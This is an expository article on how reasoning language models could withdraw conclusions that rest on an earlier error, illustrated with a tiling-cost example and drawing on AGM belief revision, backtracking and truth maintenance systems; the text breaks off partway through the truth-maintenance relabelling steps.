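# How a reasoning model should retract conclusions built on an error

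## What it takes for a reasoning model to withdraw a conclusion

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps, called its trace, before it answers. Developers train it to do this, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In a trace, the model may try one method, check a sum, give up the method and begin another. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) recounts that rewarding only correct final answers is enough to produce such behaviour. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, traces can range from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands.

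A reasoning model may find that an early step was wrong after it has built later steps on it. Retracting that step means withdrawing it and making sure nothing later rests on it, which takes more than correcting the step itself. Some later conclusions must be withdrawn too, some never depended on the step, and some depended on it but also have other support. Logicians and computer scientists were studying how a reasoner should sort these cases decades before language models could write a reasoning trace.

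Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating intermediate tokens as a record of thinking. A trace can resemble the steps a person would take without showing how the model reached its answer. So saying that one line of a trace rests on another can mean either that the later line follows logically from the earlier one, or that the earlier text changed what the model went on to write. The logical relation determines which lines the model should retract, while the causal one matters for getting it to stop relying on them.

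### Why earlier text binds later text

Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time and choose each in the light of the prompt and everything written so far. For a prompt x and an output y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the probability of the whole output is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Once the model has written y₅, that token sits to the right of the bar in every later factor. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this property "causal commitment" and regards it as the main structural weakness of such models, because the model cannot roll back an early error by itself. It can write "wait, that was wrong", of course. But the correction is one more piece of text, and the wrong line stays above it for the model to read again at every later token, unless some outside program deletes it. (Diffusion language models, which fill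 in a whole block of text over several passes, are an exception. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that can revise an early answer after working out the reasoning below it, though it sometimes locks in too soon.)

A commitment is a claim, assumption or choice in the trace that later steps treat as settled. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a commitment becomes entrenched. The model draws an initial hypothesis, then writes its reasoning with that hypothesis already in the context. Text that agrees with the hypothesis is now more probable than text that contradicts it, so reasoning that looks like a free search is biased towards the hypothesis. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses "commitment" in a different sense, for the point in a trace where the final answer settles. A trace usually has at most one such point, but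 it may contain dozens of commitments in the first sense, which are the kind a model might need to retract.

How much damage an early error does depends on how strongly it weighs on later steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a rough formula for this. Let q_t be the chance that step t fails, let q be the chance that a step fails when everything before it is correct, and let c measure the pull of earlier errors. Then

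q_t ≈ q + c (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_{t−1}), which works out to q_t ≈ q (1 + c)^{t−1}.

With q at 1% and c at 0.1, the chance of failure at step 20 is about 6%. These values are illustrative, since the paper presents the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit values for q or c. The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard and that an error's influence never fades. A successful retraction would break the second assumption by removing the withdrawn error's term from the sum.

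A model's commitment to a conclusion can also carry over into later answers. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 left reasoning from earlier turns out of the context for the next turn. OpenAI's guide states that GPT-5.6 models include it by default when it is available. Developers cannot read this raw reasoning, so they cannot delete a faulty step from it, but they can use a setting to exclude all reasoning from earlier turns.

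### The hall example

Suppose a model is asked how much it costs to tile the floor of a hall and fit skirting (the board along the foot of the walls), and whether the job fits a budget of £700. The hall measures 12 m by 15 m. Tiles cost £3 per square metre, and skirting costs £2 per metre. The problem also includes a quote, Q, which caps the price of the job at £680. The model writes six steps.

| Step | Claim in the trace | Rests on | Right outcome once the error is known |
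|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The area is 170 square metres | The measurements | Withdraw: 12 × 15 is 180 |
| S2 | The tiles cost £510 | S1 and the tile price | Withdraw |
| S3 | The perimeter is 54 m | The measurements | Keep |
| S4 | The skirting costs £108 | S3 and the skirting price | Keep |
| S5 | The total is £618 | S2 and S4 | Withdraw |
| S6 | The total is under the £700 budget | S5, and separately Q | Keep, because of Q |

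The measurements are right, but the multiplication in S1 is wrong. A justification is a record of the premises and the inference that support a conclusion, and the third column gives a bare version of one for each step. The dependents of S1 are the conclusions that rest on it directly or through other steps: S2, S5 and S6. The model has to withdraw S2 and S5. It can keep S6, which loses its support from S5 but is still supported by Q, since a job that costs at most £680 costs less than £700.

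The model then repairs the calculation. The area is 180 square metres, so the tiles cost £540, and adding the unchanged £108 for skirting gives a total of £648. The arithmetic now supports S6 again, alongside the quote.

A reasoning model writes its trace in sequence, but the support between steps forms a graph. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) represents a state of reasoning as such a graph, where each node is a result that the model infers from its parent nodes. S3 comes after S1 in the trace but has no link to it in the graph. Most of the difficulty of retraction comes from this mismatch between the order of writing and the order of support.

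### Four tasks

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three stages: detecting an error, locating the step where it first occurs, and correcting the solution. In that paper, correcting means producing a new solution with the right final answer. A model could pass that test by solving the whole problem again, which would not show what it can withdraw and what it can keep. For retraction, the last stage needs to be split in two, which makes four tasks.

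The model first has to notice the error. In the hall example, the later steps give no sign of it, because the £618 total is under both the budget and the quote's cap. The model would have to redo the multiplication or get a signal from outside.

Finding the source of a mistake is a separate task from noticing it, because a mistake often shows up only some steps later. Suppose a tile shop prices the same floor at £540. This conflicts with S2, which correctly multiplies 170 by 3 to get 510 but starts from a false premise. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt for this task to ask the model for the step that derailed the reasoning, and to warn it that a misreading or an unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps before it shows.

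To withdraw a conclusion, the model has to trace forward from S1 through the steps that depend on it. Changing "170" to "180" corrects one line but leaves the £510 and the £618 unchanged. Searching the text for "170" wouldn't find either figure, because neither contains that number.

The model must also keep or restore conclusions that do not rest on the error. It should never question S3 and S4, but it should check whether S6 has other support. The rule Doyle (1992) gives in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* is to keep a belief while an independent justification remains and abandon it when the last one goes. If support returns later, the model should restore the conclusion. Without the quote, for example, it would have to withdraw S6 along with S5, and should then reinstate S6 on reaching the new total of £648.

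### Withdrawing too little and withdrawing too much

Under-retraction is keeping a conclusion whose only support is gone. A model that corrects the area to 180 but still reports a total of £618 has under-retracted. So has a model that announces a correction but keeps using the old value. *FoE* (2026) calls these "fake corrections". Over-retraction is dropping a conclusion that still has good support, such as the £108 for skirting, or S6 while the quote stands.

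In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) describes a similar pair of dangers in arguments between people. Frequent retractions can disrupt a discussion, but someone who never retracts, even when faced with cogent arguments, hardly counts as a reasonable discussant.

A score based on final answers can miss both errors. If the quote is removed from the problem, a model that withdraws S5 but still asserts S6 has under-retracted. Its verdict is still true, because the real total of £648 is also below the £700 budget. If the budget were £640, the same behaviour would give a false verdict, because £618 is within that budget and £648 is not. Over-retraction is even harder to detect from the final answer, because a model that discards everything and redoes all six steps will probably still arrive at £648, though it uses more tokens and risks a new error at each step.

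Under-retraction can leave a falsehood in the answer, while over-retraction mostly wastes work, so in a six-line trace it makes sense to discard anything doubtful. This makes less sense as the work gets longer. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that research a question over many rounds of web searches. An early claim shapes the agent's later queries, its choice of evidence and its draft report. Even if that claim is wrong, some of what the agent finds afterwards will be sound, and discarding it means having to search for it again.

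### Going back to before the mistake

The simplest way to retract a conclusion is chronological backtracking, which means returning to an earlier point and discarding everything written after it. The term was narrower in older search programs. *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976) describes the traditional method as changing the most recent reversible choice, whether or not that choice was related to the failure. Current systems for language models usually try to go back to where the error occurred. In the method described in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one discrete thought at a time. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model identifies the first faulty thought, and a surrounding program cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there.

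In the hall example the first faulty thought is S1, so the cut leaves only the problem statement. It rightly removes S2 and S5, but it also removes S3 and S4, which are correct and didn't use the area. It removes S6 too, so the model has to work out again that the quote settles the matter. If the model had dealt with the skirting before the floor, it would have kept the perimeter and the £108, because they would have come before the cut.

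Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* gives a larger example of the same loss. A program is colouring a map of the United States so that no two neighbouring states match. It colours the states along the Mississippi, then some western states, ending with Arizona, then the whole of the East. When it returns to the West, it gets stuck at Nevada because of the colour it gave Arizona or an earlier state. Jumping straight back to Arizona is the right move, but it erases the colours of the eastern states, even though the coloured states along the river keep changes in the West from affecting them. Ginsberg's remedy is to recolour Arizona and leave the East alone.

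The crude method of cutting the trace at the mistake still has advantages. A step can depend only on earlier steps, so the cut removes everything that depends on the mistake, and nobody needs a record of which steps those are. This prevents under-retraction as long as the cut falls early enough. But if the model blames S2 instead of S1, the cut leaves the 170 in place and the new steps start from it again.

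Dependency-directed backtracking withdraws the assumption that caused a contradiction and only the conclusions that depend on it. Stallman and Sussman introduced the name in 1976. Their paper *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* describes a program that recorded a justification for each fact it deduced, listing the earlier facts and the rule behind it. Ginsberg counts this technique among those that still lose the East, so using recorded justifications to find the faulty assumption does not by itself protect unrelated work. Applying the definition strictly to the hall example gives the outcome in the table, but someone or something has to supply the third column, because an ordinary trace does not include it.

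Five views of how to retract differ over what the standard should be and where the work should happen:

- AGM belief revision, which takes its name from the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, asks for minimal change: remove the bad belief and give up as little else as possible.
- Truth maintenance keeps a record of the reasons for each conclusion and lets the conclusion stand only while one of those reasons holds.
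- Trained backtracking makes retraction a skill of the model itself, as when Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, train models on worked solutions that take a wrong branch, return to an earlier state and go on from there.
- Erasure removes the mistake from the text that the model reads, out of concern for what *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes, the pull of a wrong passage on later reasoning even when a warning accompanies it.
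- External dependency tracking hands the bookkeeping to a separate program, such as the one that He, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Grounded Continuation*, which records what each claim rests on and looks up what a withdrawal affects.

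## Minimal change as the standard: AGM belief revision

The case for minimal change is that a reasoner that drops a belief without cause wastes the work that went into it. New information gives it cause to drop beliefs only when the information conflicts with what it already believes, and then only enough of them to end the conflict. A reasoner that drops more than that needs a reason for stopping where it does, because the same licence would let it throw out everything. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, call this assumption of minimal change "maximal retention". Unlike truth maintenance, the policy needs no record of why the reasoner holds each belief.

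*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) developed the operations that most later work builds on. The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM theory represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. In this language, ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q or both", p → q means "if p then q", and p ↔ q means "p if and only if q". The conditional p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. A belief set K contains all its consequences, so K = Cn(K). Nobody has worked out every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as everything a reasoner is committed to accepting, whether or not the reasoner has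 noticed it.

Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Other sentences may have to go too, so that what remains does not imply p.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Levi identity builds revision from the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept p, the reasoner first withdraws the denial of p and then adds p. Contraction is therefore where the hard choices lie.

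### The eight revision postulates

AGM theory does not prescribe one correct way to revise. It lays down postulates that any rational way should satisfy, six basic and two supplementary. For the examples, take the hall from the previous section. Let a be "the area is 170 square metres" and s be "the skirting costs £108", and let K = Cn({a, s}). The reasoner has no opinion on r, "the hall has a radiator". (Here a counts as an ordinary belief that could be true or false. It is really a slip in multiplication, and errors of inference make trouble for the theory that a later section takes up.)

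| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences | If K * ¬a contains ¬a and s, it contains ¬a ∧ s |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The reasoner accepts the new information | K * ¬a contains ¬a |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new one | K * r may contain r ∧ s, but no view on whether the client has paid |
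| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If nothing conflicts, the reasoner drops nothing | K * r keeps a and s |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Accepting a possible truth never leaves a contradiction | K * ¬a does not contain a |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference | K * ¬(a ∧ s) = K * (¬a ∨ ¬s) |
| Superexpansion (supplementary) | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that revising by p and then adding q would not | If K * ¬a lacks r → s, then K * (¬a ∧ r) lacks s |
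| Subexpansion (supplementary) | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, learning both together loses nothing that the two steps would keep | If K * ¬a contains s and lacks ¬r, then K * (¬a ∧ r) contains s |

Vacuity enforces minimal change when the new information is consistent with K. When it conflicts, Vacuity no longer applies, and Inclusion excludes nothing, because K + p is then contradictory and contains every sentence in the language. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) describes an "amnesic" revision that satisfies all eight postulates. It keeps everything when there is no conflict and otherwise keeps only the new information and its consequences, so an amnesic reasoner that learns ¬a forgets the price of the skirting. The logician Hans Rott concluded that it is "a pure myth" that existing theories of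 revision rest on minimal change. His claim is fair about the postulates but too strong for the theory as a whole, which also covers how to choose between possible losses.

### Choosing what to give up

Suppose the reasoner believes a, its figure for the floor's area, and a → b, its price rule, where b is "the tiles cost £510". The tile shop then tells it that the tiles will cost £540, so ¬b. The sentences a, a → b and ¬b cannot all be true. The success postulate requires the reasoner to accept ¬b, so it must give up either the area or the price rule.

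Before the news, K = Cn({a, a → b}), which also contains b. By the Levi identity, the reasoner contracts K by b and then adds ¬b. Partial meet contraction begins by listing the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply b. With only the letters a and b in the language, there are two, and a selection function picks the better one or keeps both as equally good. The contracted set is whatever the selected remainders have in common:

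K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p),

where K ⊥ p is the set of remainders and γ is the selection function.

| Remainders selected | K ÷ b | K * ¬b | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cn({a}) | Cn({a}) | Cn({a, ¬b}) | Keeps the area and drops the price rule |
| Cn({a ↔ b}) | Cn({a ↔ b}) | Cn({¬a, ¬b}) | Keeps the price rule and rejects the area |
| Both | Cn({b → a}) | Cn({¬b}) | Drops both and leaves the area open |

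The middle row is the right answer in the hall example, but neither remainder contains the other, so the reasoner cannot choose between them just by trying to lose as little as possible. Maxichoice contraction takes that aim to its limit by always selecting exactly one remainder, which causes a different problem. In terms of possible worlds (complete descriptions that settle every sentence), it allows just one new world in which b is false. Once the reasoner adds ¬b, only that world is left, so the reasoner has an opinion on everything. For example, it might learn the price of some tiles and conclude that the hall has a radiator. Full meet contraction goes to the opposite extreme by selecting every remainder, and it produces the amnesic revision.

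A central theorem of the field shows that the revisions built in this way from partial meet contraction are exactly those that satisfy the six basic postulates. To satisfy the supplementary ones as well, the selection function has to follow a consistent order of preference. Gärdenfors's version of that order is epistemic entrenchment, which ranks sentences by how useful they are in inquiry. A general law usually ranks above a single fact, because it explains more. Write p < q when q is more entrenched than p. If p is not a logical truth, the rule is

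q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and p < (p ∨ q).

The disjunction p ∨ q is equivalent to ¬p → q, so the test is whether the reasoner would keep q even on the supposition that p is false. In the hall example, let the price rule a → b be more entrenched than b, and let a ∨ b be no more entrenched than b. The price rule then survives the withdrawal of b, because b ∨ (a → b) is equivalent to a → b. The area fails the test, so it is withdrawn along with b.

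A ranking of worlds by plausibility can express the same choice. The worlds that fit everything in K rank highest, and the rest follow in order. After revising by p, the reasoner believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where p is true. Here the reasoner ranks the world where a and b are both false above the world where a is true and b is false. When it learns ¬b, it moves to the first world and concludes that the area is not 170.

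Entrenchment and rankings of worlds both produce exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates, which is a further argument for AGM theory. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Belief Revision* that the postulates in effect require the reasoner to choose consistently, as though it ranked its beliefs by strength. A reasoner that breaks them has no stable view of which beliefs deserve more trust.

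But logic alone cannot supply the ranking. Dalal's operator, described in *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012), is the best-known attempt to do without a judgement of trust. It measures the distance between two worlds by the number of letters on which they differ, and moves to the nearest worlds where the new information is true. In the original world, a and b are both true. Making only b false changes one letter, while making both false changes two, so the operator keeps the wrong area and abandons the price rule.

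### Recovery and the move to belief bases

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. Five of them resemble those for revision: the result is closed, contains nothing new, no longer contains p unless p is a logical truth, equals K if p was never in K, and does not depend on how anyone words p. The sixth is Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under the Recovery postulate, a reasoner that withdraws p and later accepts it again gets back every belief it lost. Without Recovery, a reasoner could give up everything except logical truths at every withdrawal and still satisfy the other five postulates. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends Recovery on this ground, as a version of minimal change.

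Recovery requires a reasoner who gives up p to keep the conditional p → q for every belief q in K. Sometimes this is harmless, as when someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then finds it and seems to return to her original beliefs. Recovery is harder to accept in the Stanford Encyclopedia's Cleopatra example. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child at all. The reader then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery restores the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either.

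The same thing can happen in the hall example. Suppose a reasoner has no quote at first and, because it distrusts its arithmetic, withdraws "the total is under £700" and with it "the total is £618". The quote then arrives and shows that the job costs less than £700. Under Recovery, the reasoner again believes that the total is £618, because it kept the conditional "if the total is under £700, it is £618". Recovery also does little to prevent amnesia in revision. The conditionals it preserves take effect only if p returns, so they don't help a reasoner that withdraws p in order to accept ¬p.

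Dropping Recovery is difficult. A natural replacement, core-retainment, lets the reasoner discard a belief only if that belief contributes to implying p. It looks weaker than Recovery, but for belief sets it implies Recovery. Severe withdrawal, a well-studied operation without Recovery, keeps q when withdrawing p only if q is more entrenched than p. As a result, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, withdrawing at least one of them removes the other. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for belief sets that does without Recovery. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) suggests that the disagreement over Recovery depends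 partly on what contraction is meant to describe, because Recovery is natural on that paper's own reading of contraction but open to doubt if contraction is an actual change of mind.

Another remedy is for the reasoner to contract a belief base, which is a finite set of sentences that it holds in their own right. Its other beliefs are derived from the base and disappear when they lose their support. Two bases can yield the same beliefs and still lead to different revisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's base is {p, q}, while Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}. When both learn that the party will oppose the proposal, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

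For the hall example, let t be "the total is £618", u be "the total is under £700" and c be "the quote caps the price at £680". One possible base is

{a, a → b, s, (b ∧ s) → t, t → u, c, c → u}.

To withdraw a, the reasoner deletes one sentence. It can then no longer derive b or t, but it keeps s and still derives u from the quote. This is the right outcome for every step the base represents, and it requires no ranking.

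The result depends on which beliefs are in the base. If the reasoner wrote "the tiles cost £510" (b) and "the total is £618" (t) as separate lines, and so entered them as basic beliefs too, deleting a leaves both in place, which is under-retraction. An ordinary trace does not mark which of its lines are basic.

Partial meet contraction also works on belief bases, but there it does not satisfy Recovery. A postulate called Relevance prevents needless losses instead. Kernel contraction, a more general method, finds every minimal set of basic beliefs that implies the unwanted sentence and removes at least one member from each. Two such sets imply u, one by way of the area and the other by way of the quote, so a reasoner must remove at least one belief from each to stop believing u.

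Contradictions are also easier to repair in a base than in a belief set. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, and the reasoner can't tell from it which sentences led to the contradiction. An inconsistent base still contains only particular sentences, and the reasoner can remove some of them to restore consistency.

### Revising more than once

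Suppose the reasoner has accepted the shop's price of £540 and rejected its belief that the area is 170. The shop then rings back to say it made a mistake and the tiles do cost £510. The eight postulates do not settle whether the reasoner should go back to believing that the area is 170. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) points out that the postulates leave (K * p) * q open when q contradicts K * p. The answer depends on how the reasoner ranks the worlds after its first revision, and AGM revision produces a new belief set without a new ranking.

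*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) proposed four more postulates, which constrain how revision changes a reasoner's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned something further. In these postulates, K stands for the reasoner's whole epistemic state, including its ranking, and the equations compare the resulting beliefs.

- DP1: if q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Learning that an animal is a bird and then that it is a red bird has the same effect as learning only that it is a red bird.
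- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Later information that contradicts p cancels it, as though the reasoner had never learned p.
- DP3: if K * q contains p, then so does (K * p) * q. Learning p first cannot stop the reasoner from believing p after q.
- DP4: if K * q does not contain ¬p, then neither does (K * p) * q. Learning p first cannot cause the reasoner to reject p after q.

In terms of worlds, revising by p preserves the order among the p-worlds and the order among the rest. No p-world becomes less plausible relative to a world where p is false. For the reasoner in the hall, the second call contradicts the first, so DP2 requires dropping the £540 and restoring the 170. Jin and Thielscher prove that amnesic revision satisfies the other three postulates but violates DP2.

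DP2 is the most disputed of the four. Freund and Lehmann proved that it contradicts the AGM postulates if revision depends only on the belief set. Their proof revises first by a contradiction and then by a logical truth. The logical truth implies that the contradiction is false, so by DP2 the two revisions together have the same effect as the second alone, which leaves any consistent K unchanged. But after accepting a contradiction, every reasoner has the same belief set, the whole language, so the second revision must give them all the same result. All consistent belief sets would then be identical, which is absurd. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids this result because two reasoners with the same belief set may have different rankings.

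The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to DP2 on other grounds, using a case that Pacuit and colleagues examine. Two witnesses report that the coins in two boxes both lie heads up. More reliable witnesses then report that both lie tails up. Finally, the most reliable witness reports that the coin in box 1 lies heads up. That last report doesn't concern box 2, so the reasoner should still believe that its coin lies tails up. But "both tails" contradicts "box 1 heads", so DP2 cancels the entire middle report and the reasoner goes back to believing that the coin in box 2 lies heads up. Pacuit and colleagues reply that the case leaves out whether the coins and the reports are independent, and they build models that give the intuitive answer once this is specified. Their reply defends the theory, but it requires whoever applies the theory to specify these relationships. In a trace, the same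 problem can arise when one step combines two claims. If a model takes in "the area is 170 and the perimeter is 54" as a single input and later rejects the area, DP2 cancels the perimeter as well.

The four postulates still allow some needless losses of belief. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is not a bird. The colour has nothing to do with the species, so the belief that the animal is red should survive. Craig Boutilier's method of natural revision satisfies all four postulates but loses this belief. It moves only the most plausible red worlds to the top of the ranking, and in those worlds the animal is a bird. The worlds where it is not a bird keep their old order, in which red and not-red were equally plausible, so the expert's news leaves the colour open. Jin and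 Thielscher exclude natural revision by adding a postulate of Independence, which says that if a world where the new information is true was at least as plausible as one where it is false, it must become strictly more plausible. Seeing that the animal is red then makes the red non-birds more plausible than the other non-birds, so the belief survives the expert's news.

Friedman and Halpern doubt that adding postulates is the right way to make progress. They argue that nobody can judge a postulate without what they call an ontology, which describes what the reasoner's state consists of and whether the reasoner knows its observations to be true or merely believes them. If observations count as knowledge, the reasoner can never observe p and later ¬p, so DP2 never applies. If observations only compete with existing beliefs, the Success postulate fails. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist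 who believes that heavy objects fall faster, drops a textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial.

This criticism matters for reasoning models because a model that writes "wait, step 3 is wrong" may be mistaken. Under Success, the model has to accept the correction and then look for beliefs to drop. Logicians have developed versions of revision without Success, in which the reasoner can reject an input that is less credible than the beliefs it contradicts.

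### What exact revision costs to compute

The standard decision problem asks whether a sentence q belongs to K * p, given formulas for K and p. Its difficulty can be compared with that of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the letters makes a formula true. Programs called SAT solvers tackle satisfiability directly, but no known method solves every case quickly. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) reports a 1992 result by Eiter and Gottlob that approaches to classical propositional revision are Π₂ᴾ-complete. Such problems have the form "for every X there is a Y", and as far as anyone knows, they stay hard even for a program that can settle any satisfiability question in one step.

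The problem's complexity varies with the operator. According to *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017), it is Π₂ᴾ-complete for Satoh's operator and Θ₂ᴾ-complete for Dalal's. Problems in the latter class can be solved with a number of satisfiability checks that grows only logarithmically with the input's size. The problem stays just as hard for Dalal's operator even when every formula is a conjunction of clauses with at most two letters each, of which at most one is unnegated. Repeated revision need not be much harder. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a program can process a sequence of different kinds of revision with only polynomially many satisfiability checks.

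Caution accounts for some of the computation that revision requires, because a reasoner that keeps only what all the best outcomes share has to consider every one of them. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* studies a revision that picks a single outcome instead. This makes the decision problem easier, and the formula for the new beliefs is no longer than the old formula and the new information combined. However, when outcomes tie, the choice between them is arbitrary.

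In richer logics, a contraction function can satisfy every AGM postulate and still be impossible to compute. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2024) studies a broad class of logics that can express infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, including the temporal logics that engineers use to check software. Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that every belief set containing infinitely many non-equivalent sentences has such uncomputable functions, because uncountably many contraction functions satisfy the postulates and there are only countably many programs. Other contraction functions are computable, and the paper constructs an infinite family of them for one temporal logic.

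These are worst-case results, and small problems are easy. The base for the hall example uses six letters, which gives 64 worlds, few enough for a program to list. A trace with a hundred independent claims gives 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10³⁰, so the program would have to work on formulas with a solver. It would also need the trace translated into logic and its claims ranked. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that AGM theory requires such preferences but offers little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. When the tile shop's price arrives, the program still needs a ranking from outside the logic to trust £3 per square metre over 170 square metres.

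## Recorded reasons as the standard: truth maintenance systems

Suppose a model calculates that the tiles for the hall will cost £510 by multiplying an area of 170 square metres by £3. If it learns that the area is wrong, it should retract the £510, because it now has no more reason to believe that figure than £509. It can decide this without ranking its beliefs. Truth maintenance generalises from such cases. A derived conclusion is credible only because of its reasons, so it should stand only while a recorded reason for it stands.

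Keeping the conclusion any longer can do harm, because the reasoner may use it as evidence. A model that still believes the £510 figure when it works out that 180 × 3 is 540 might resolve the contradiction by rejecting the correct area. The AGM postulates don't prevent this, since they allow rankings under which the reasoner keeps the £510 after giving up the area it came from. A record of reasons also explains why the reasoner believes something. A logically closed belief set is little help with this because each belief in it follows from all the others, as Doyle points out in his 1992 paper.

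Stallman and Sussman's circuit program recorded justifications that an engineer could read to see how the rules had worked on a problem. The program used them to determine which facts were active under a given hypothesis and to narrow its search after a failure. Doyle (1977) argued in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* that recorded justifications let a program update its beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis and pinpoint the assumptions behind any belief. In his 1978 master's thesis, he turned the bookkeeping into what McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes as an independent module, which could serve many kinds of problem solver. Doyle published the system in 1979.

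The problem solver draws the inferences and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, which stores the reports and works out which claims currently have support. The system handles a claim such as "the tiles cost £510" as a bare symbol, and only the problem solver uses its meaning. If the problem solver reports that S2 follows from S1, the system accepts the link without checking it.

### Nodes, justifications and labels

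In Doyle's 1979 system, each claim has a node, and the usual justification has the form (I, O, c). I and O are lists of nodes, called the in-list and the out-list, and c is the node that the justification supports. Every node is labeled either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed, which does not mean false). A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out, and a valid justification makes c in. When S1 goes out, the system stops believing that the area is 170, but it does not yet believe that the area is something else. That belief would need its own node and justification.

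A justification with an empty out-list is monotonic, which means that new beliefs can never invalidate it. A non-monotonic justification has something on its out-list, so it works as a default that holds until evidence turns up against it. This suits a model that trusts its own arithmetic unless it finds a slip. Let A1 be "the multiplication in S1 is right" and E1 be "S1 contains an error". The record for the first step is then

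({ }, {E1}, A1) and ({measurements, A1}, { }, S1).

A1 is in as long as E1 is out, and S1 is in because the measurements and A1 support it. If the model redoes the sum and gets 180, it adds a justification for E1. E1 is then in, so A1 and S1 go out without the model having to delete anything.

A labelling is legal if the consequent of every valid justification is in and every node that is in has a non-circular argument built from valid justifications. If all the justifications are monotonic, exactly one labelling is legal, but non-monotonic justifications may allow several or none. For example, if the recorded rules are to use the quote unless the model uses its own estimate, and to use the estimate unless it uses the quote, either choice is legal. The justification ({ }, {p}, p), which supports p exactly when p is out, allows no legal labelling.

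The ban on circular arguments stops claims from keeping each other in after their original support has failed. Suppose the model checks its area by dividing £510 by £3, gets 170 and records this as a second justification for S1. When it later finds the slip in the multiplication, the first justification for S1 fails. The second still looks valid because S2 is in, but S2 is in only because S1 is in. Without the ban, both claims would stay in with no support from the measurements. Under the second condition both go out, since any argument for S1 now leads to S2 and back to S1. The division would have returned whatever area the model had started from, so it was not an independent check, though it reads like one in a trace.

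### Relabelling

A node may have several justifications, and the system marks one valid justification as its current support. When the reasoner adds or removes a justification and this changes a node's label, the system updates the rest in a few steps:

1. It collects every node whose current support depends on the changed node, directly or through others, and sets their labels aside as undecided.
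2. For each undecided node, it looks for a justification that is valid on the labels already settled. If it finds one, the node is in, with that justification as its current support. If all the node's justifications have definitely failed, the node is out.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing more changes.
4. Any nodes still undecided depend on one another in a loop. If the loop is monotonic, they all go out. If it passes through an out-list, the system has to try a labelling and check that it is legal.
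5. If a node that stands for a contradiction is now in, the system starts the backtracking procedure.

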